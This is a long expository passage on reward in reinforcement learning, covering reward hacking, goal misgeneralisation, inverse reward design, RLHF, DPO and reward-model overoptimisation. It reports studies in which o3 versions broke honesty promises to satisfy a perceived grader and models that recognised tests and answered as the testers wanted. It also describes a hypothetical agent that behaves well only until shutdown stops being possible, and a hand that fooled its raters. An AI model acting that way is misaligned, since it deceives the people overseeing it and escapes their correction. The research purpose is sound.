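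Cheating and caring about the grader aren't the same thing. A model may have picked up a habit of skipping difficult tests without any reasoning about rewards, while a model that does reason about them may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards:

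1. Train one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one programming style and the developer wants another.
2. Train a second copy on documents that swap the two.
3. Compare how often the copies use the first style.

If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the developer instead has a negative gap.

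The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gap was 86 points in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original model. The effect extended beyond programming style. Late in the o3 run, whether the model kept an explicit promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

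Several remedies from 2026 reduce cheating without removing the fault in the reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares some of them on a small model that had already seen examples of cheating. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but two variants that used special instructions damaged the model's real performance, one of them reducing it to zero. Penalising detected cheating worked better, as did removing the examples of cheating before reinforcement learning began. Other methods work inside the model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict each training update to directions typical of honest learning, which delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematics. The method in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a successful attempt less credit if the model's internal activity resembles its activity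 when it takes a shortcut.

A penalty for cheating changes the reward and covers only the cheating that someone can detect. After several of its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Qi and colleagues say the industry has no general solution.

### The reply that these are just bad rewards

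A defender of reward can answer that in each of these cases someone wrote the wrong reward, and the agent learned the behaviour it rewarded. On this view, such mistakes are no more an objection to reward than a typing error is an objection to programming.

The designers could indeed have written better rewards. In the boat race, subtracting 1 point for every step before the finish is enough. Racing straight to the line then gives a return of −50, compared with −80 for circling for ever and −82 for circling before racing. Booth's participants could have given a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent was fed. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a reward can even penalise tampering if the state records its effects. Their definition of reward hacking assumes that a true reward exists. These failures therefore differ from the one in the museum task, where no reward on the given states would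 have worked. Instructions and demonstrations can be wrong too, so the problem isn't unique to rewards.

But we could repair the boat's reward only because we knew about the lagoon and the game can easily detect a boat crossing a line. Pan and colleagues mention a recommendation service meant to improve its users' well-being. Its designers can't measure well-being, so they reward clicks or viewing time. A function that assigns the right number to each recommendation may well exist, but it doesn't help if nobody can write it down or compute it.

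A nearly correct reward doesn't solve the problem either, because the theorem covers any proxy that reverses even one comparison. How much this matters depends on how well the agent searches. A designer can fix faults as agents find them, and for a weak agent that may be enough. But the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues saw suggest that a stronger agent may find a fault that no earlier agent revealed.

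Skalse and colleagues also suggest that even a narrow task needs a reward that covers human values in general, which may be impossible to write. The owner of a cleaning robot cares about the cat, the neighbours' sleep and much else that a reward for clean rooms leaves out. That reward is therefore a proxy for everything the owner cares about, and by their theorem it is hackable. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition, and a robot with few abilities can clean a room safely under a very incomplete reward. The argument is stronger for an agent that can do many things besides clean.

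OpenAI suggested in 2016 that designers could rely less on handwritten rewards. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. A person could also rate the agent's runs, and a small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. An agent could also infer a sensible reward from many similar games, but OpenAI warned that this inference could also go wrong. If most racing games only lightly penalize driving off the road, the agent may conclude that it matters little in a setting with much higher stakes.

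## Correct rewards that teach the wrong goal

A correct reward can still produce an agent that does the wrong thing. The tidying robot, for example, learned to carry toys to the door instead of the box.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied failures of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation keeps the skills it learned in training but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward, so it earns little of the real one. Scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward distinguishes this from reward hacking. The boat that circled in the lagoon outscored human players, which shows that its reward was wrong, whereas the pile of toys by the door would score zero under a reward that was correct.

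In goal misgeneralisation, an agent acts competently but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know in advance. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot often showed it the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. But when they replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle, from one penalty to the next, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving an agent's ability to plan can make this kind of failure worse.

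"Goal" here describes only behaviour. Shah and colleagues don't require the agent to represent a goal internally or want to reach it.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the run and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

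An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, which makes the raw success rate misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. In another replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the agent's reward hardly changed. (Langosco and colleagues did find some sensitivity to the coin. Their agent missed it less often than a policy that ignored it completely would have.)

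When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and randomizing more levels reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues kept the coin near the end but varied its position over the last fifth of the level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

### Why the training data can't settle it

The original agents failed despite a correct reward and plenty of training, for reasons that apply well beyond this game:

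1. Training visits only some of the possible transitions.
2. Many reward functions agree on all of those transitions and differ elsewhere.
3. A reward function affects training only through the rewards it gives on the transitions the agent visits, so the data can't favour one of these functions over another.
4. What the agent does elsewhere therefore depends on the learner's own biases, such as the structure of its network and its random starting point.

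In CoinRun, we can compare the real reward with one for reaching the right-hand wall:

| Transition | In training? | "Reach the coin" | "Reach the right wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses empty floor | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Runs into a monster | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the coin beside the wall | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Reaches a coin in mid-level | No | 10 | 0 |
| Reaches the wall, coin left behind | No | 0 | 10 |

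If we swapped the coin reward for the wall reward and ran the training again with the same random numbers, every transition would earn the same reward as before. Every update would therefore be the same, so the finished network would be identical, and we couldn't tell from it which reward we had used.

This argument shows that an agent could learn the wrong goal, not that it is likely to. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version, which also shows only that training that is ambiguous between two goals *may* produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in new situations. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour goals that depend on simple features or that give more frequent feedback. In another of their tests, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It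 chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had favoured neither colour nor shape, but colour evidently influenced the network's choice more.

Even "reach the right wall" may be too simple a description of what the CoinRun agent learned. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the agent's value estimates, which had guided its training, were highest just before the wall. The agent's policy and value estimates had generalised differently, although they were trained together on the same reward.

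An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal and the intended one sometimes conflict in training. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Some agents trained on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Shields had never earned a reward, and the agents had eaten apples in training, so the data did contain evidence of the right goal. But pursuing shields had reduced their reward too little for training to remove the habit. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps didn't have the problem.

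### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The agent with the misleading partner received its past rewards as an input, so it had access to the penalties, but it kept following the bot. This behaviour fits poorly with the usual description of such agents as trying to maximise reward.

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a trained agent's habits and is not, in general, what the agent aims at. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press makes the robot more likely to repeat what it just did. The press strengthens the habits that led to it, which were recognising rubbish, gripping it and finding the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. Turner was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods, in which the reward changes the network but need not be one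 of its inputs.

Training selects agents that earn high reward, but this doesn't determine which goal they learn. In CoinRun, training selected just as strongly for moving right. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly pursue things like food and love.

Turner's claim is also consistent with cheating, since a model can cheat on its tests without caring about the grader. Turner uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward over doing the task when it can't do both.

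Some algorithms do make reward the target. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, credits the writer gwern with arguing that a broad range of them do. An agent that searches a model of its environment for the actions with the highest predicted reward pursues predicted reward by design. A policy-gradient method could also produce a network that learns from rewards during a run, if the network receives them as inputs and using them helps it earn more reward.

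Language models are a more serious problem for Turner's argument. The robot learned about the button after its habits had formed, but a language model has read about rewards and graders, the processes that score answers, before its reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen reasoning about the grader from the start. Turner has since accepted this and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise on its own in ordinary training.

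Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training on many kinds of task may favour a simple goal that works everywhere, because every task can reinforce it. Suppose a model initially reasons about its grader in one attempt in 10,000, and each update raises the odds of this by 1%. A hundred updates from one kind of task raise the odds only 2.7-fold. If the reasoning carries over between ten kinds of task, a hundred updates from each raise the odds about 21,000-fold, to roughly two to one. A habit that helps with only one kind of task is reinforced by only that task's hundred updates. The growth stops if these narrower habits become so good that thinking about the grader no longer raises the score.

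Good behaviour in training doesn't tell us which view is right. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that reward-seeking, a collection of useful habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that training favours. As with the coin and the wall, a useful test has to distinguish between these possibilities.

Højmark and colleagues did this by changing what versions of OpenAI's o3 believed about the grader, as described in the last section. If reward had only shaped habits, a new belief about the grader should have made little difference. In one test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

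| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the documents that taught these beliefs, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences, so the late version mostly followed the grader's preference over its developers'. In the tests of programming style, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the models' responses to differences between other parties changed comparatively little.

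This is strong evidence that reward can teach more than habits, at least to a language model without safety training. It doesn't show that the model pursues reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Following a grader's preferences is also quite different from tampering with the reward, although the model that Qi and colleagues trained on exploitable tasks was willing to do both.

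Redwood Research describes a more direct check called an honest test. Developers truthfully tell a model that it controls its own training process in an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that seeks reward in the current run should do so, while one with a habit of finishing tasks has no particular reason to. But the model may not believe the developers, and if they train it not to take the reward, it may learn only to distrust the test. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised a choice between the grader and the user as a test and picked the answer they thought the testers wanted.

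Turner was right that reward isn't by definition an agent's target, as the CoinRun agents show. But his prediction that trained agents won't come to pursue reward looks much weaker for language models than for the robot with the button.

### More varied training

Placing coins randomly in 2% of levels helped substantially in CoinRun, but some other games need more. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a small share can fail. If returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour in only 1% of training levels, an agent that always pursues that goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, and if it ends within 0.01 of the best return, it may produce this agent. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training on random levels taught the wrong goal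 unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

They got better results by choosing levels according to regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's own. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is. Its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep choosing ones where the cheese is somewhere else. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels. When given the best possible return, their most flexible method performed well in all three games, even when the goals differed in only one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate that return, it did worse than random selection in one game.

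These methods need a way to produce levels where the cheese isn't in the corner, and a correct reward in those levels. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate every feature that happens to stay fixed during training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants after it starts, when the user wants video calls.

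Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person to choose between two guesses about the reward. Their company's method produced the guesses partly from unscored images of the new levels, and the person chose by looking at two pictures. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, better than 59.13% but far from perfect.

Varying the training situations helps least against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues note that a model that correctly anticipates the grader gets high reward, so training cannot penalise its strategy. Adding situations doesn't help if the grader is right in all of them, because "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" earn the same reward. Where the grader is wrong, training favours the model that follows the grader. The two goals also lead to different behaviour where there is no grader, but those situations provide no reward to learn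 from.

### Continued reward after deployment

An agent that misses a coin gets a lower reward, so if it keeps learning after deployment, training can gradually correct the mistake. This requires continued updates as well as rewards. The agent with the misleading partner received penalties in testing, but they no longer changed its network.

Shah and colleagues tested continued learning in a small world that never resets, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more are standing: the probability that a new one appears is about 0.22 per step when five are left, but one in a million when none are. At first the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster always increases its reward, so it would need the same improvements whether the goal was to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. Then it becomes good enough to clear the forest, and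 its reward stays near zero for a long time. Eventually trees return, and the agent learns to leave them alone when few remain.

In other runs, the researchers set the chance of regrowth in an empty forest to zero. The agent still cut down the last tree and never recovered. Its reward was correct and it kept learning throughout, but with no trees left, no action could earn any reward.

Continued reward corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it, and usually only after many repetitions, because each update is small. That is acceptable for a robot that leaves parcels at the wrong door, if someone checks the deliveries and the company can tolerate losing a few, but not for a system whose first serious mistake could destroy a chemical plant. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical agent that pursues the wrong goal but knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. Such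 an agent would behave well while people could still correct it, so there would be no minor early mistakes to learn from.

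## Learning the reward from people

Someone who can't write a correct reward for driving may still drive well, and would notice at once if a car mounted the pavement. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer a reward from what people do and choose, instead of setting it by hand.

### Rewards from demonstrations

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a designer writing a reward for driving would have to list everything that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from recordings of a good driver and looks for a reward under which that driving would be optimal. An agent can then learn from this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

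Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. Ng and Russell preferred learning a reward to copying the driver's policy because a reward carries over to new situations. For example, a reward for arriving quickly and safely still applies when a closed road makes a list of turns unusable.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy then earns zero and is therefore optimal.

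A walker in a corridor of three squares always goes to the right-hand end and stays there. Each reward below is for arriving in a square or staying in it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The margin is the value of the walker's move minus the value of the other move, summed over the three squares.

| Left | Middle | Right | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.9 |
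| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.8 |

All four rewards make the walker's behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell choose the one with the largest margin, because it distinguishes the walker's policy most clearly from the alternatives. They limit the size of the rewards, since doubling them all would otherwise double the margin, and they can add a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. Linear programming then finds this reward, as it did for Alice's tasks.

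Choosing the reward with the largest margin is only a rule of thumb, though. The last row fits someone who wants the coffee at the right-hand end, and the second fits someone avoiding a draught at the left-hand end. Both people walk the same way here, but they would walk different ways in a building where the coffee was somewhere else. The agents that learned to run to the wall instead of the coin faced a similar ambiguity, except that they were given rewards and had to learn how to behave.

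Maximum-entropy methods, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead pick the reward that makes the recorded runs most probable. They assume that people usually do what earns more but sometimes don't, and that a run with a return 1 higher is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. If a driver takes the motorway on 73 mornings out of 100 and the coast road on the other 27, the motorway's return must be about 1 higher. A reward of zero would make both roads equally likely, so it no longer fits every set of runs. But these methods also assume that people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their return, so a driver who takes the coast road out of habit will appear to value it.

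Even perfect knowledge of how someone behaves in one environment doesn't determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing people who choose in this partly random way under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine it. A second discount factor helps partly because adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is a potential and γ is the discount factor, leaves behaviour unchanged, but the same addition generally changes behaviour under a different discount factor.

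The ambiguity does no harm when the goal is only to perform about as well as the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. Suppose the driver cares about some weighted sum of minutes and hard stops, and averages 20 minutes and one hard stop per trip. A car with the same averages does exactly as well, whatever the weights are.

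### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to explain how an agent could treat a written reward as evidence. Alice programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her training map contains none.

Suppose Alice's reward is −1 for each square of dirt and −2 for each square of grass. Lava gets 0 because she never set a value for it. In the real world, the robot can drive straight to the target over four squares of dirt and two of lava, or take a detour over eight squares of dirt. Taken literally, her reward gives the lava route −4 and the detour −8, so the lava route scores higher.

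The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* asks which intentions would have led Alice to write what she wrote. The model is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(k × average intended return in training)

The return is that of the behaviour the written reward produces in training, and k is larger for more careful designers. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each possible intention. Since the training map has no lava, intentions that differ only about lava fit equally well:

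| Intended reward for lava | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 16 | −8 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −8 |

Even if the robot knows that it is uncertain about the reward, it drives through the lava when it maximises the average, because the average reward for lava is still 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it compare the worst cases, −24 for the lava route and −8 for the detour, and it takes the detour.

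The same reasoning protects against some reward hacking. In another test, two sensors agreed about every square in training, and Alice's reward happened to rely on one of them. On the new map, one sensor classified some squares as the target while the other classified them as grass. The robot accounted for the fact that Alice could equally have meant either sensor, and went to a target on which both agreed.

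In simulations with maps that were 5% lava, these robots avoided lava much better than robots that took the reward literally. They did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had sometimes already labelled lava as a target. A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't consider will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold, so the paper suggests that the robot should ask the designer.

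A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, instead of one that works in all of them. The robot then infers a common intention from these rewards.

### Choosing between clips

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Few people can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot, but most can tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better.

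A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to each step. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these numbers over the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is taken to be

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

If the sums are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. A difference of 1 raises it to 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger player wins. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces 73% to 71% and means that no prediction exceeds 95%.

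The formula depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, so adding 5 to the reward for every step doesn't change the result when the clips are equally long. The researchers fixed the average reward at zero.

The agent trained on rewards from the current reward model while people compared new clips of its behaviour and the reward model learned from their answers.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
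|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Close to it or better in some games, well short in others |
| Repeated backflips | 900 | Consistent, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Staying level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Level for much of each run |

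The tasks in the first two rows have known rewards, which the agent never saw. Those in the last three have none, and the researchers compared the clips themselves. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair, so the experiments with known rewards needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For an Atari game, computing cost about $25 and labour about $36, according to the paper.

People sometimes gave the agent better guidance than the true reward did. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, but the raters favoured any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their judgements did better than the same kind of learner trained on the game's own score.

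The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had not been trained on clips from an agent that good at returning the ball.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined human comparisons with expert demonstrations. Without using the game's score, their agent beat an imitation-learning baseline in seven of nine games and played better than humans in two. The researchers also found cases where the agent hacked the learned reward.

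### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Helpfulness in a conversation is even harder to write down as a reward than a backflip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of 40 contractors judged the model's outputs.

1. Contractors wrote good responses, and the model learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
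2. Contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings, using 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the language model to score highly on the reward model, using 31,000 prompts.

The result was InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

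For a language model, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward normally comes only at the end. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that an ordinary reward model's scores taken halfway through picked the better of two responses only 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. After he also trained the scores at earlier tokens to predict the final score, the best model picked correctly 88.9% of the time. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the new score dropped sharply at the mistake.

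Training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting one, π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's responses, so a KL of 3 means that a typical response is about e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as it was under π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kinds of text the reward model was trained on.

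### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and response y, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

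r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. The formula then predicts human choices from the two policies alone, so designers can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

For example, let β = 1. The starting model gives response A a probability of 0.2 and response B 0.1, and the current model gives them 0.4 and 0.05. The ratios are 2 and ½, so the implied rewards are log 2 and −log 2. They differ by 1.39, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 80%. If the person chose A, training makes A a little more likely and B a little less. If the person chose B, training pushes the other way, four times as strongly, because the prediction was further off.

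Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model without a separate reward model and without having the language model produce responses during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. DPO still involves a reward implicitly, since the trained model is the best policy for the reward that its own probabilities imply.

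### When a reward model stops being a good guide

The exact solution also shows why a reward model can be accurate and still dangerous. For example, 999 in 1,000 of a model's responses might be good and the other nonsense, and the reward model might score the good ones 0 but mistakenly give the nonsense 10. It is then right about 99.9% of what the starting model produces. The best policy produces nonsense 0.7% of the time with β = 5, but 96% of the time with β = 1, because the nonsense then gains a weight of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect mathematically and conclude that designers should judge a reward model by the policy it leads to, since its average error on ordinary responses can hide such mistakes.

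Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimised against the small models and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

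One way to optimise is best-of-n: produce n responses and keep the one the small model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. It peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the pattern looks like this:

| Responses to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
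| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. In their experiments, the KL penalty only had the effect of stopping early, because the true score at a given distance was the same with or without it. They warn that this may depend on the settings.

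Random errors in the small reward model can't by themselves explain the fall. If its scores were the true scores plus well-behaved noise with the same variance as the true scores, half of any gain in its score would be a gain in the true score, which would therefore keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

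DPO is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used another language model's judgements to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as persisting in every approach, including simple selection among responses.

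More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The formula also tells designers how far to optimise: K should grow in step with log M, since going further risks over-optimisation.

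They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best score reached and log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes between them. √M fit much worse, at 80.3%. The slow growth is therefore better established than its exact form. Nobody has yet tested the law with human preferences.

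### Raters who disagree or are fooled

In the experiments with artificial judges, the judge's preferences are correct by definition, but real raters make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues found that in most of the Atari games, agents trained on human comparisons often did only about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer artificial ones. They suspected that the cause was errors by the contractors who made the comparisons and inconsistency between them.

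Disagreement among raters is harder to handle than error. If 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones, the formula fits a reward difference of log(60/40) ≈ 0.4, the same as if every rater mildly preferred short answers. An agent that maximises this reward gives everyone short answers. Raters could also mark two clips as impossible to compare, and Christiano and colleagues left those pairs out of the data. The reward model still assigned a number to each clip, so it ranked pairs that the raters had said they couldn't compare. This is the concern about completeness raised earlier in the example of the walk and the breakfast.

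Raters can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from the 2017 work that was trained on human feedback and learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball. If raters can't see the difference on video, collecting more comparisons only reinforces the reward model's error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements leave out this gap between raters' judgements and what people want.

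### Whether reward turned out to be enough

A defender of reward can point out that little changed for the agent. Christiano and colleagues write that once there is a reward model, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem remains. The agent that learned to do backflips received one number at each step and nothing else from the raters. The raters only helped to find the right numbers, and Sutton's hypothesis does not depend on those being easy to find.

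A critic can answer that the numbers were the hard part, and that people had to keep supplying information as the agent changed. In Pong, a reward model that stayed fixed after the first comparisons led to endless rallies. The lava robot goes further, because it doesn't maximise the reward it was given. When it compares the worst cases of whole routes, its objective may not even break down into a reward for each step. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by taking the worst case separately at each step, which amounts to an ordinary reward with −10 for lava.)

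The critic's evidence is more about designers than agents, since a correct reward for Pong exists. But the endless rallies show that designers can't always collect people's judgements once, turn them into a fixed reward and leave the agent to optimise it. Someone can keep watching an agent learn a backflip, but a rater may not be able to tell which of two attempts at a long proof or a large program is better. This is one reason designers have turned to rewards that a computer can check.

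## Language models trained on outcome rewards

A computer can check the answer to a competition mathematics problem by comparing it with the known answer, and it can check a program by running tests. Neither check needs a reward model trained on people's preferences. An outcome reward is 1 if the final result passes and 0 if it doesn't. Training a language model on outcome rewards tests how much a learner that starts with a great deal of knowledge can improve from a right-or-wrong signal alone.

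The MDP is the same as in training on human feedback. The state is the prompt and the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward usually comes at the end. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the transitions are deterministic and that the discount factor is usually 1 because responses have a limited length.

The state contains everything the model has written, so a reward on the last transition can easily depend on whether the final answer is right. Finding right answers is harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a model that chose tokens at random would almost never solve a problem. A base model has learned to predict human text, so it is much more likely to produce a right answer.

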